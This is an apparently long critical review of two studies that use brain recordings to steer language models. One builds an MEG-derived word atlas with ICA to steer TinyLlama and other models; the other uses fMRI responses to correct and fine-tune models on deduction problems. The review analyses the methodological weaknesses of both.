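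### A word atlas made of predictions

The obvious way to build a word atlas would be to average the windows recorded around each word. But the words in the stories occur fewer than six times each on average, and single MEG recordings are noisy. Andric therefore fitted a ridge regression that predicts a window's 128 numbers from three features of the words:

- the change in the word's embedding, a vector that a GPT model computes for it (Andric gives no formula, but the name suggests the distance from the previous word's vector);
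- the logarithm of the word's frequency;
- its part of speech, such as noun or verb, coded as a number.

The regression included each feature at delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second. Andric matched each window to the word that had begun most recently, then averaged the predicted patterns over all occurrences of that word. Andric divided the recordings into five groups and predicted each group with a regression fitted to the other four, so that no regression predicted stories it had been fitted to. This produced one atlas for each of the 12 volunteers, and Andric averaged these to get the final atlas.

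Each atlas entry is therefore a value that the regression predicts from the word's embedding change, frequency and part of speech, not a measurement of what happened in anyone's brain when they heard the word. The recordings affect the entry only through the regression's weights.

### Independent component analysis

The atlas has 128 numbers for every word, and none of them has an obvious meaning. To find axes that might, Andric used independent component analysis (ICA). This method treats each observed list of numbers *x* as a mixture of hidden quantities *s* that vary independently of one another:

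*x* = *As*

The researcher has only *x*, and the method estimates both the hidden quantities and the matrix *A* that mixes them. A sum of independent quantities usually follows a bell curve more closely than the quantities themselves do, so the method undoes the mixture by looking for axes along which the data look as little like a bell curve as possible. Principal component analysis requires only that its scores be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

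Neuroscientists often use ICA to clean recordings. A blink, for instance, adds a disturbance to the brain signals picked up by many MEG sensors at once. Wang and colleagues used ICA to split the MEG recordings into components, then removed those that best matched separate recordings of eye movements and heartbeats.

ICA leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary. Flipping the signs of one hidden quantity and the matching column of *A* leaves the product *As* unchanged. So ICA can find an axis that runs between rare and common words, but it doesn't determine which end is positive.

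Andric applied ICA to the atlas rather than to the recordings, and fixed the number of axes at 20 in advance. Each word then had 20 scores. Andric named the axes by comparing the scores with independent word lists and automatic grammatical labels, before looking at any steering results. Four axes matter for what follows:

- Axis 15, the frequency axis, correlates with log frequency at 0.51. Andric reports this for 13,632 words, without explaining how that fits with a vocabulary of 9,153.
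- Axis 2, the animacy axis, separates words for living things from words for other things. The difference was *d* = 0.53 after Andric statistically removed the effects of frequency, word length and surprisal (how unexpected a word is in its context).
- Axis 13 separates grammatical words, also called function words, from content words.
- Axis 19 separates nouns from verbs.

Part of speech was one of the features used to produce the atlas, so the last two names are less informative than they look, and Andric treats them as sanity checks.

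Andric also tested all 20 axes against published ratings of concreteness, pleasantness and emotional arousal. After correction for multiple testing, 25 of the 60 tests were significant, but the correlations were weak. One of the strongest, with concreteness, was −0.13, which explains less than 2 per cent of the variance.

### How stable are the axes?

Andric worried that the axes might reproduce GPT's own statistics, because the atlas was built partly from GPT embeddings. Rebuilding the atlas without them produced four axes that correlated with the originals at 0.82 to 0.95, ignoring sign. Replacing GPT's embeddings with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, produced correlations of 0.64 to 0.93, so GPT's embeddings do not account for the axes.

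The other two features mattered far more. Without part of speech, the axes linked to it correlated with the originals at less than 0.3. Without log frequency, the correlation for the frequency axis fell to 0.19, and Andric concludes that this axis is "supervised rather than emergent". The study's main brain-derived direction therefore depends on the same word counts as the text-label directions it is compared with.

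To check whether field spread, where one source reaches two sensors at once, had affected the atlas, Andric rebuilt it with a measure that discounts the near-zero phase differences that field spread produces. The frequency axis stayed fairly close to the original, with a correlation of 0.74, but the other axes had correlations of only about 0.35 to 0.48. This run used four volunteers and part of the stories, so those lower correlations may be due to having less data as well as to the new measure.

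Andric also looked for the atlas's features in the fMRI recordings of the same volunteers. Log frequency had a weak but significant link to the fMRI signal when Andric assumed that the blood response peaks at 4 seconds (an average correlation of 0.082, against 0.073 by chance), but not when he used the default of 6 seconds (*p* = 0.08). Results for individual volunteers were inconsistent, and Andric calls this part of the study exploratory.

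### From hidden states to brain axes

The next step connects the atlas to a language model. Andric ran the stories through TinyLlama, saved a hidden state *h* for each word, and used ridge regression to fit an adapter, a linear map that predicts the word's scores on the axes:

*f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*

The model stays unchanged. Each row of *W* holds the weights for one axis, and scaling that row to length one gives the brain-derived direction for steering. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, this direction is a filter, and Andric did not convert it into a pattern.

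Andric tested the adapter on words not used to fit it. The reported *p*-values suggest that these were about a fifth of the 9,149 words. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual atlas scores for TinyLlama and a second small model, Qwen2-0.5B.

| Axis | TinyLlama | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy (2) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Noun/verb (19) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Frequency (15) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
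| Function/content (13) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The two models agree closely, which suggests that the adapter picks up something about the words that both models represent. These figures don't measure brain alignment, because Andric's adapter predicts a table that a regression had already smoothed. They are much higher than the 0.18 that Subramanian and colleagues reached with EEG, but that 0.18 was for predicting a recorded signal, including its noise.

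### Steering by model, layer and axis

For each direction, Andric generated 1,400 texts of 256 tokens, with four texts per prompt from 50 prompts at each of seven strengths. The main measure was the adapter score, the value that the adapter assigns on the relevant axis. Its effect size compares texts steered in the positive direction with texts steered in the negative direction, rather than with unsteered text.

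The table gives these effect sizes. For Qwen2-0.5B and GPT-2, Andric reports one selected layer per axis, shown in brackets. Effects marked "n.s." were not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Axis | TinyLlama, layer 4 | TinyLlama, layer 11 | TinyLlama, layer 20 | Qwen2-0.5B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (15) | −0.85 | 0.55 | 0.26 | *p* = 0.001 (12) | −0.03, n.s. (6) |
| Function/content (13) | 0.19 | −0.21 | −0.11 | 0.44 (4) | 0.30 (6) |
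| Noun/verb (19) | −0.27 | 0.32 | −0.01, n.s. | 0.21 (16) | 0.14 (3) |
| Animacy (2) | −0.12 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 (12) | 0.11, n.s. (12) |

The frequency axis produced the largest effects in TinyLlama and none in GPT-2, so Andric describes it as model-dependent. The function/content axis moved the score in all three models, and Andric presents it as the best evidence that steering carries over across models. The selected layers differ between axes. For the noun/verb axis in Qwen2-0.5B, the table uses layer 16, although Andric had also tested layer 12 and found a weaker effect. Choosing the layer after seeing the results makes effects look larger than they would in a fresh test.

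In TinyLlama, all four effects change sign between layers 4 and 11. Andric treats the layer 4 results as secondary because of these reversals and because the effects there were less consistent across prompts. The layer 4 results include the largest effect in the table, −0.85 for frequency.

One explanation Andric offers is that the sign of an ICA axis is arbitrary. This is hard to accept if, as the paper describes, every adapter learned to predict the same atlas. ICA fixed the signs once, when it produced the 20 axes, so a higher score meant the same thing for every layer and model. Andric's other explanation, that the layers encode the property differently, seems more plausible. It would mean that an adapter can predict scores on an axis well from a layer where steering along the adapter's weights has the opposite of the intended effect.

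The function/content axis has a similar problem across models. Andric repeated the test on texts matched for perplexity, so differences in fluency could not explain the result. In Qwen2-0.5B, steering raised both the adapter score (*d* = 0.44) and the ratio of function words to content words (*d* = 1.06). In TinyLlama, the ratio also rose (*d* = 0.61), but the adapter score fell (*d* = −0.24). Both adapters are supposed to measure the same axis, so the score and the ratio should move together in both models or in neither. Andric writes the TinyLlama effect without its minus sign and calls the steering consistent.

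### Which measure counts?

Andric gives two incompatible accounts of how to weigh these results. In the section on steering, changes in the text are the primary evidence and the adapter score is "a manipulation check", a test of whether the intervention worked as intended. Two subsections later, the changes in the text are "secondary evidence because adapter-score effects are the primary criterion".

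The first account is easier to defend, because the adapter supplies both the direction and the score. Let *w* be the adapter's weights for an axis. Adding *αw*/‖*w*‖ to a hidden state changes its score to

*w*·(*h* + *αw*/‖*w*‖) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *α*‖*w*‖

At the steered layer, positive steering always raises the score, whether or not the model's output changes. Scoring the finished text in a separate run without steering would avoid this guaranteed increase, but the score would still come from the adapter that supplied the direction. Andric does not specify which method the study used.

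Steering at layer 11 of TinyLlama looks more successful by the text measures. It changed the proportion of nouns by *d* = 0.82, the ratio of function to content words by 0.74, and the rate of words for living things by 0.17. For the frequency axis, average log frequency rose by 0.77 according to one passage of the paper and by 0.92 according to others, with no explanation for the difference.

Andric discounts the first two results because part of speech was one of the features used to build the atlas. Log frequency was another. Andric lists both as sanity checks in the abstract, but calls log frequency "the primary independent outcome" for the frequency axis in the results section. Of the four text measures, only the one for living things uses a property that was not among the atlas's features, and its effect is the smallest.

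### The comparison at layer 11

At TinyLlama's layer 11, Andric compared the frequency axis with a text probe for log frequency and with the difference-of-means direction described earlier.

| Direction | Effect on log frequency (*d*) | Effect on perplexity (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-derived (frequency axis) | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Text probe | −0.30 | +0.45 |
| Difference of means | 1.67 | −0.07, n.s. |
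| Random | −0.02, n.s. | not reported |

If the values in each group follow a bell curve with equal spread, an effect size gives the probability that a text steered towards common words has a higher average word frequency than one steered towards rare words. That probability is about 74 per cent for the brain-derived direction, 88 per cent for the difference of means, and 42 per cent for the text probe, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

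The brain-derived direction therefore clearly beat the text probe on both frequency and perplexity. But the difference of means, which also came from text labels, had almost twice the brain-derived direction's effect on frequency, with no detectable rise in perplexity, so the brain-derived direction did not beat text labels in general. Its only advantage over the difference of means was a small drop in perplexity. On the same assumptions, a text steered towards common words had the lower perplexity about 56 per cent of the time.

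Andric describes this drop as an improvement in fluency. If the perplexity effect compares positive with negative steering, as the main measure does, it shows only that steering towards common words gave more predictable text than steering towards rare ones. Text steered in either direction could still be less fluent than TinyLlama's unsteered text.

The brain-derived direction and the difference of means were also almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01, or an angle of 89.4 degrees. TinyLlama's hidden states have 2,048 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. So the two directions are no more alike than random ones, even though both make the model write more common words.

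### Andric's interpretation

Andric takes the comparison as evidence against the charge of circularity, the suspicion that the brain-derived axes merely recover statistics of text. If they did, the reasoning goes, the brain-derived direction should behave like the text probe, and it does not. Andric suggests that the detour through brain data acts as "a functional filter" that isolates causal structure the probe misses. (This use of "filter" has nothing to do with filters and patterns.)

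The difference of means does not fit this argument well. It used no brain data, yet it steered the model the intended way more strongly than the brain-derived direction did. Something other than brain data can therefore determine whether a frequency direction works, and the fitting method is an obvious candidate. The paper does not describe how Andric fitted the text probe.

Andric reads the near-perpendicular angle as a sign that TinyLlama has more than one subspace related to frequency. Andric suggests that the difference of means follows a "direct statistical direction" while the brain-derived direction is "more naturalistic", which would explain the lower perplexity. Multiple subspaces are plausible, since Braun also found that clearly different directions can steer the same behaviour. But the angle alone is weak evidence for them, because one direction is a filter and the other a pattern,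 and those can point far apart even for a single property. The only evidence that the brain-derived direction is "more naturalistic" is the small drop in perplexity.

Andric acknowledges several weaknesses in the paper, including field spread, the sign reversals, errors by the automatic grammatical tagger, and the weak fMRI results. Andric also concedes that the strongest steering axis's "semantic purity is limited" because it is a supervised frequency axis, and says future work should separate it from other properties of words. Andric calls the steering results modest and does not claim that other axes and layers are unsteerable.

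Other researchers should be able to check this work, because the recordings are public and, according to Andric, a GitHub repository contains the code, settings and commands for reproducing every reported result. The first details to check there would be how the text probe was fitted and how the adapter scores were obtained, since the paper's main comparison and its largest table depend on them.

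## Did the brain recordings add anything to those axes?

Andric answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that the brain-derived direction and the text probe behave differently. A more direct test is to work out what the axes would have looked like if the MEG recordings had been pure noise. The method is simple enough to do this with algebra. Andric does not make the argument that follows, and it holds only if the code does what the paper describes.

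### What an atlas entry contains

Andric's regression had nine inputs for each two-second window: the three text features, each at three delays. (Because of the delays, some inputs describe words heard half a second or a second earlier.) Call this list of nine numbers *x*. The regression predicts the window's 128 numbers as

*xB* + *c*

where *B* is a table of fitted weights with 9 rows and 128 columns, and *c* is a list of constants. Suppose for now that Andric fitted a single regression. Averaging the predictions over all occurrences of a word gives its atlas entry:

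entry = *x̄B* + *c*

Here *x̄* is the average of the word's inputs, which anyone could compute from the transcript and its timing. The recordings affect only *B* and *c*.

A word's score on an ICA axis is a weighted sum of its 128 atlas numbers. If *u* is the list of those weights, the score is *x̄Bu* plus a constant. *Bu* is a list of nine numbers, one for each input, so every axis is a weighted sum of text features. Two words with the same average features therefore get the same score on every axis, however differently the volunteers' brains responded to them.

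The recordings could still matter by setting the weights. For example, if the volunteers responded strongly to word frequency, it would get large weights in *B* and account for much of the variation in the atlas. But ICA removes most of this influence.

### Why the weights drop out

ICA normally begins with whitening, which rescales and recombines the data so that the resulting scores are uncorrelated and all have a variance of one. *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) points out that rotating whitened data leaves it white, so there are many ways to whiten the same data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) therefore says that whitening "solves half of the problem of ICA". For the other half, ICA looks for the rotation that makes the scores look least like a bell curve.

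Suppose that *B* has full row rank, which means that none of its nine rows is a weighted sum of the others. One could then recover the nine text features in *x̄* from the atlas's 128 numbers. Whitening either the atlas or the text features produces nine uncorrelated scores with a variance of one, each a weighted sum of the text features. Any two such sets of scores differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

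The search for the best rotation therefore covers the same candidates and reaches the same answer whatever *B* is. Running ICA on the atlas gives the same axes, apart from order and signs, as running it on the text features alone. This is true even if Andric's regression was fitted to noise, because weights fitted to noise almost never have a row that is an exact combination of the others.

Statisticians call the property behind this result affine equivariance. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) states that multiplying the data by any invertible matrix changes at most the order and signs of the scores. *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator* (Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2015) requires this property of any proper ICA method, even when the data do not come from independent sources. That matters here because word frequency and part of speech are clearly not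 independent. According to *Consistent Distribution Free Affine Invariant Tests* (2024), three common ICA algorithms have the property, including symmetric FastICA, which finds all the axes at once.

### A case with four words

Suppose four words are described by two features, frequency (1 for common, −1 for rare) and noun (1 for nouns, −1 for verbs). In a regression fitted to real recordings, the coefficients for a word's atlas entry would be (2, 1) for frequency and (0, 1) for noun. In a regression fitted to noise, they would be (0.1, −0.1) for frequency and (0.2, 0.3) for noun.

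| Word | Frequency | Noun | Atlas from recordings | Atlas from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Common verb | 1 | −1 | (2, 0) | (−0.1, −0.4) |
| Rare noun | −1 | 1 | (−2, 0) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| Rare verb | −1 | −1 | (−2, −2) | (−0.3, −0.2) |

The two atlases look very different. When plotted, each set of four words forms a slanted parallelogram, and whitening turns both parallelograms into squares of the same size. The most common form of whitening leaves the first square tilted about 18 degrees one way and the second about 37 degrees the other way.

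ICA now has only one angle to set. To measure how far the scores are from a bell curve, it can average their fourth powers, which gives 3 for a bell curve with a variance of one. If *θ* is the angle between an axis and the frequency edge of the square, this average is 1 + sin²(2*θ*). It is 2 when the axis runs along a diagonal and 1 when it runs along an edge. Since 1 is farther from 3, ICA lines its axes up with the edges. In both atlases, one axis then gives common words 1 and rare words −1, and the other gives nouns 1 and verbs −1. The noise atlas therefore yields a perfect frequency axis, although its values are much smaller and its recordings contained nothing about frequency.

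### Where the recordings could still matter

The exact result requires ICA to keep every dimension of the atlas. Andric kept 20. Nine inputs and one set of weights would give an atlas of at most nine dimensions, so the extra dimensions probably come from the five groups of recordings. Andric predicted each group with a separate regression, so a word's entry combines up to five sets of weights, in proportion to how often the word occurs in each group.

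The entry is still a weighted sum of quantities that the transcript determines, but there are more of them. Each group contributes the word's nine average inputs and the share of the word's occurrences that fall in that group, which makes 50 numbers. The shares must add up to one, which leaves at most 49 dimensions. Some of these dimensions have little to do with language, so two words with the same features can get different scores simply because they occur in different stories.

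The recordings may have influenced the axes through the reduction from 49 dimensions to 20. ICA software usually reduces dimensions by keeping the combinations with the most variance, and the variance depends on *B*. If ICA kept only one dimension in the four-word example, frequency would account for about 95 per cent of that dimension's variance in the first atlas, and the noun feature would account for about 99 per cent in the second. Andric's recordings may similarly have helped determine which text features the 20 axes represent. That would be a contribution if the selection reflected how the volunteers responded to words, but noise would also have produced a selection.

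How the features are coded also matters. Andric coded part of speech as a single number, which puts the categories in an arbitrary order. If each of, say, 20 categories had its own yes-or-no column instead, the five groups together would need over 300 rows of weights. *B* has only 128 columns, so it could not have full row rank, and the recordings would influence what information the atlas lost. The same would be true if "embedding change" meant the whole difference between two word vectors, because the GPT2 vectors that Wang and colleagues provide with the recordings have 1,024 numbers each. In either case, each axis would still be a weighted sum of text features, but the recordings would affect the weights more.

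The choice of ICA algorithm could also make a difference. Miettinen and colleagues report that symmetric FastICA gives the same axes from different starting points. A version that extracts the axes one at a time is not affine equivariant if it starts at random, because its results depend on the order in which it finds the axes. *A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (Wei, 2014) analyses the symmetric version in detail. That version still starts from an arbitrary rotation and improves it step by step. With 20 axes, the rotation has 190 angles. If several features have nearly bell-shaped distributions, many rotations of them fit ICA's criterion almost equally well, and small differences between atlases could then lead to different axes.

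So the recordings may have affected Andric's axes, but only by changing how the axes combine text features, and any such effect could have come from noise.

### Andric's checks reconsidered

Andric's main checks removed or replaced text features and kept the brain recordings. Removing or replacing GPT's embeddings left the axes largely intact, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.95. That doesn't show that the axes depend on the recordings, because the inputs still included log frequency and part of speech, which would have produced similar axes even if noise had replaced the recordings.

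When Andric left out log frequency, the correlation for the frequency axis fell to 0.19. A fall of this kind follows from the algebra, because without that input an axis can follow frequency only through features that correlate with it. The volunteers' brains may well have responded to how common each word was, but the atlas could not record that response unless frequency was one of the inputs. Andric's phrase "supervised rather than emergent" is therefore accurate for all 20 axes, since none of them could emerge from the recordings alone.

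Andric also compared axes from odd-numbered and even-numbered volunteers. Agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than usual, because Wang and colleagues played everyone the same stories in the same order, so both groups had identical text features. Noise in one group's recordings should not reappear in the other's, but the shared text features could make the axes agree anyway. The two atlases in the four-word example would pass this test perfectly, even though one came from noise.

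One check did change the brain measure, using a measure of synchrony that discounts field spread. The resulting axes correlated with the originals at only about 0.35 to 0.74. If the recordings had no influence and nothing else had changed, these correlations should have been close to 1. This is some evidence that the exact version of the argument fails in practice, most likely because ICA kept only some of the dimensions. The evidence is confounded, though, because this run also used only part of the stories, which changed the text features. A change in the weights also shows only that the measure matters, since two different samples of noise would give different weights too.

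The animacy axis is the most interesting case, because animacy was not one of the inputs. The effect was still *d* = 0.53 after Andric's controls, but these did not include part of speech. Words for living things are nearly all nouns, so part of speech alone could produce an effect of this size. For example, suppose every word for a living thing is a noun, and 40 per cent of other words are. An axis that scores nouns one standard deviation above other words, and is otherwise unrelated to animacy, would then separate words for living things from the rest by about *d* = 0.55.

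Comparing living nouns with non-living nouns would show whether the axis captures anything more. If a difference remained, it would still have come through the text features. For instance, words for people may tend to follow particular kinds of words, and the delayed inputs would capture that pattern. The animacy result could then be a real finding about word statistics but not about the brain.

### Other explanations for the steering result

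The algebra also changes what the steering comparison was comparing. The adapter is a ridge regression from hidden states to axis scores. If *H* is the table of hidden states and *y* the list of target scores, both with their averages subtracted, the regression's weights are

*w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + *λI*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. These weights are linear in the target: if *y* is the sum of two scores, *w* is the sum of the weights for each. Andric's targets are weighted sums of text features, so the brain-derived direction is the same weighted sum of text probes, one for each feature. With the same words and the same penalty, one of those would be the probe for log frequency, the very direction that Andric compared it with.

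Yet one direction raised log frequency and the other lowered it. The most likely reason is that they were fitted differently, for example with a weaker penalty on the text probe. Refitting the text probe with the same penalty and the same words as the adapter would test this.

One of the other features may instead have caused the steering effect. The frequency axis has a correlation of only 0.51 with log frequency, so frequency accounts for about a quarter of its variance, and part of speech may account for some of the rest. A direction that makes the model write more grammatical words, many of them very common, would raise the average log frequency even if it had no effect on the choice between a common noun and a rare one. Measuring log frequency among content words alone would distinguish the two explanations.

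The text probe's failure at steering is also weak evidence of how well it captured frequency. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, scores methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it. A comparison of brain-derived and text-label directions should report both scores and cover more than one layer. A comparison at layer 4 alone, where the brain-derived frequency axis steered the wrong way, might have suggested that the brain-derived direction was the one that failed.

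The difference of means may have done best because it is close to a pattern, while the other two directions are filters. The same distinction helps with the angle of nearly 90 degrees. If *w* is the adapter's weights and *v* the difference of means, then

*w·v* = mean score of common words − mean score of rare words

The cosine is this gap divided by the product of the lengths of *w* and *v*. If the gap is 1 and the lengths are 5 and 20, the cosine is 0.01, even though the adapter separates the two groups of words. But that is far below the 0.2 to 0.3 that is typical between a probe's weights and its own pattern in larger models, so the mixture of features in the axis probably also lowers the cosine. Andric could convert the adapter's weights into a pattern and compare that with the difference of means.

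The lower perplexity may result from the greater share of common words, which are easier to predict on average. If one token in ten goes from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and nothing else changes, perplexity falls by about a fifth. Andric found that the frequency effect persisted among texts matched for perplexity, so that effect is unlikely to be a by-product of fluency. The perplexity effect could still be a by-product of word frequency.

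The text probe fits this account, since it lowered frequency and raised perplexity. The difference of means fits less well because it raised frequency the most but had no detectable effect on perplexity. It may have made the text less fluent in some other way that cancelled the expected drop in perplexity.

The stories are in Chinese, but TinyLlama was trained mostly on English text. A tokenizer built mainly for English usually splits many Chinese characters into several tokens, and it splits rare characters more often than common ones. A direction fitted to frequency in these hidden states could therefore partly reflect how many tokens each word was split into. This would affect the brain-derived direction and the text directions alike, so it doesn't explain why one beat another, but it does make the ranking a poor guide to other models. Qwen2-0.5B would be a better model for repeating the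 comparison because it was trained on much more Chinese.

### What survives

The steering effect is real, whatever role the recordings played. Even if the recordings had been noise, Andric would have shown that a probe trained on a mixture of text features can steer better than one trained on a single feature. That result would be useful if it still held in a comparison with a fairly fitted text probe. Rerunning the whole procedure on noise recordings would show whether the real ones mattered, and would need no new volunteers.

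The objection does not apply to every brain-derived direction. Subramanian and colleagues fitted theirs to the EEG signal that each word evoked, so responses that no text feature describes could influence the weights. Andric could similarly average the recorded windows for each word instead of the predicted ones. With so few occurrences per word, this would reduce the noise only by a factor of about 2.4, but it would keep responses that the text features cannot predict.

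## Can brain recordings correct a model's reasoning?

Andric's atlas contained predicted brain responses. In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) instead used recorded responses to correct language models' wrong answers. There was one response for each logic problem that a person solved in an fMRI scanner.

### Seventy problems in a scanner

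The recordings come from a public dataset of adults solving two kinds of deduction problem. Syllogistic problems are about classes. For example, if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, does it follow that Ken is pink? Transitive problems are about order. For example, if Ned is slower than Max, Max is slower than Sam, and Sam is slower than Rob, does it follow that Sam is slower than Ned? The problems use made-up words and characters so that people can't answer from general knowledge.

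Participants read three premises and a conclusion, then had six seconds to judge whether the conclusion followed by pressing one of two buttons. Xiao and colleagues excluded seven of the 17 participants, six for missing answers or below-chance scores and one for an unusable brain image. They also dropped two contradictory problems, which left ten people and 70 problems. People in the dataset answered 86.4 per cent of problems correctly on average.

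Ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters received the same problems as text and had to reply "True" or "False". Most were mid-sized because the researchers needed models that make mistakes on problems this simple.

For each person, Xiao and colleagues started with the brain regions that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to deduction. From those regions, they kept the 10 per cent of voxels that responded most strongly to judging a conclusion compared with reading premises. They represented the person's response to a problem as the list of values in those voxels.

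### From a brain response to a push

The method starts with an encoding model. For each person and layer, a ridge regression finds a matrix *W* that predicts the brain response from the language model's hidden state *h* at the last token. Each kind of problem has its own regression, so each regression has only about 35 examples.

Next, the researchers take a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right. They compare the predicted response *Wh* with the recorded response *v* by cosine similarity, and compute the gradient *g*, which is the change in the predicted response that would raise the similarity fastest. Multiplying *g* by the transpose of *W* converts it into a change in the hidden state:

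change in *h* ∝ *W*ᵀ*g*

Suppose there are two voxels, the prediction is (1, 0) and the recording is (3, 4). The cosine similarity is 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the prediction is (0, 0.8). Raising the first voxel's prediction would lengthen the predicted pattern without turning it towards the recording, so the hidden state moves along the second voxel's weights.

Xiao and colleagues repeated this for up to 200 small steps in the middle layers. They mainly changed the output of each layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. They capped the total change at one to ten times the typical distance between a problem's representation and the average. After every five steps, they ran the model with the changes and stopped once its answer was correct.

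The ridge formula for an adapter's weights also shows what the recordings contribute here. If *H* is again the table of hidden states and *B* the matching table of brain responses, then

*W*ᵀ*g* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + *λI*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*Bg*)

This is the formula for a ridge probe whose target, *Bg*, lists how far the brain response to each problem points along *g*. The push is therefore a probe trained on about 35 problems, with labels taken from the brain recordings.

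The actual path only roughly follows this probe, because the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each number in the list. Adam's first step moves every number by nearly the same amount. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, that step points about 37 degrees away from the gradient.

### Every wrong answer became right

In six models, the method corrected every wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues compared it with two baselines. In the first, they replaced the fMRI data with random numbers and repeated the procedure. In the second, they tried as many random directions as the brain method had used, at several strengths, and counted a success if any worked. Both baselines corrected far fewer answers when the changes had to stay small. This is evidence that the recordings helped, since the baselines also benefited from repeated attempts.

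The 100 per cent figure is much less informative than the comparison. Each problem has only two possible answers, so any disturbance that flips a wrong answer corrects it. A problem also counted as solved if any one person's recording worked, and each recording allowed up to 40 checks. Individual people's recordings succeeded on 52 to 86 per cent of the problems they were tried on. If the results were independent, even a method that worked 30 per cent of the time per person would succeed for at least one of nine people 96 per cent of the time.

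The procedure also needs the answer key to find the model's errors, to choose people who answered correctly, and to decide when to stop, so nobody would know whether to intervene on a new problem. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to answers that were already right, it made 1.6 per cent of them wrong at the tightest limit and 37.6 per cent at the loosest.

Those losses could outweigh the gains. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right. Correcting 70 per cent of its 30 errors would gain 21 right answers, but making 37.6 per cent of its 70 right answers wrong would lose about 26. This estimate is rough because the test on right answers allowed fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that such losses are expected because a person's brain response to a problem may lie closer to the boundary between right and wrong than the model's representation does. If so, moving towards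 the brain response does not always move the model towards the right answer.

### Could the recordings contain the answer?

Everyone whose recording guided a correction had pressed the button for the right answer, and the recordings may have picked up the press itself. The chosen regions include the precentral gyrus, which contains the main area for controlling movement, and the basal ganglia, which also help control movement. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* lists both in the core deduction system that the meta-analysis identified, so their inclusion is not peculiar to this study. But the study selected voxels by comparing a period of reading with a period that ended in a button press, which would favour voxels that respond to pressing.

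If the two buttons produced different brain patterns, *Bg* would roughly separate the "True" problems from the "False" ones. The push would then be an ordinary text-label direction for the answer, with labels that came from people's button presses. How different the patterns were depends partly on which fingers or hands people used. Repeating the analysis without voxels that respond to movement would be a simple check.

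The preprocessing may have slightly strengthened any such signal. The software that estimated the response to each problem tuned its noise removal using groups of similar problems. Xiao and colleagues defined those groups partly by whether the conclusion was true, so the tuning favoured settings that made responses to problems with the same answer look alike.

Recordings from the deduction regions corrected more answers than recordings from the language regions or from a network that responds to many demanding tasks. We would expect this if the recordings carried information about reasoning, particularly since MIT's *Separating logic and language* describes scans in which deduction did not engage the language system. But a signal from the button press could also explain this difference.

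The encoding model may also have learned something simpler than reasoning, such as whether a conclusion contains "not". *Far from the Shallow* (2025) found that ordinary language-model representations predict brain activity mainly through shallow features of language. To isolate reasoning, it removed the parts of the representations that reflected vocabulary, grammar and meaning, then predicted brain activity from the remainder. The same step could come before fitting *W* here.

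### One direction for new problems

Xiao and colleagues also built a direction that can be used without an answer key. They averaged the successful changes across the 70 problems, separately for each layer and kind of problem, and added the result to the model's representations on new problems. This general direction raised accuracy in four of the six models. Random directions made little or no difference, even with the same search over strengths. The helpful strength varied between models, and setting it too high usually lowered accuracy.

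This result is more meaningful than the individual corrections, because the direction has to work on problems that weren't used to build it. But the direction could work without improving the model's logic. If a model outputs "True" too often, most successful corrections push it towards "False", and so does their average.

For example, suppose a model judges 50 problems with true conclusions and 50 with false ones. It answers "True" to 48 of the first group and 30 of the second, so it gets 68 right. A push towards "False" reduces these numbers to 42 and 15, which gives 77 right answers. By the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from bias, the model tells the two groups apart about equally well before and after the push. The nine extra right answers come only from a weaker bias towards "True".

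The published breakdown of the later fine-tuning results cannot show such a shift, because each of its eight categories combines true and false conclusions. The method also gives a hint of this problem, because leaving the regression's constant term out of the similarity score added a fixed offset to the push and corrected more answers, even with random signals. Xiao and colleagues describe this offset as correcting biases in the model's representations. The offset did little without the structure of the fMRI data, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false conclusions would show how much of the improvement came from a change in bias.

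### Fine-tuning on brain-guided targets

The researchers then changed the models' weights so that the models would not need a push when answering. In the first version, they trained each model to move its representations of problems it had got wrong to the positions that had produced correct answers, and to keep its representations of problems it had got right where they were. The training objective contained no written answers, but the researchers had already used the answers to determine which positions counted as successful.

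Xiao and colleagues tested six models this way on new problems with different names and adjectives, three to six premises, and every possible premise order. Accuracy rose significantly in seven of the eight categories. In the eighth, five of the six models improved, by up to 12.4 points. Most models also improved on propositional problems (such as "if P then Q"), which were not in the fMRI data.

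Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers is a stronger baseline than an untrained model. The second version therefore combined the usual training objective with similarity to the brain response. Across ten models, this beat training on answers alone by an average of 2.2 points, with gains between 0.5 and 6.4.

The headline gain of 13 points comes from one model, Mistral-7B, which scored 83.7 per cent on propositional problems with brain guidance and 70.5 per cent without it. Each figure is the best of five training runs, so the gain in a typical run may be very different.

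Some choices also favoured the combined method. For Llama2-7B, the researchers started the combined training from the model already trained with the first version, because this worked better. For two models they picked the similarity measure that gave slightly higher accuracy, and for three others they excluded people whose recordings had corrected fewer than 60 per cent of answers. Training on answers alone involved no equivalent choices. These small advantages matter because the average gain was only 2.2 points.

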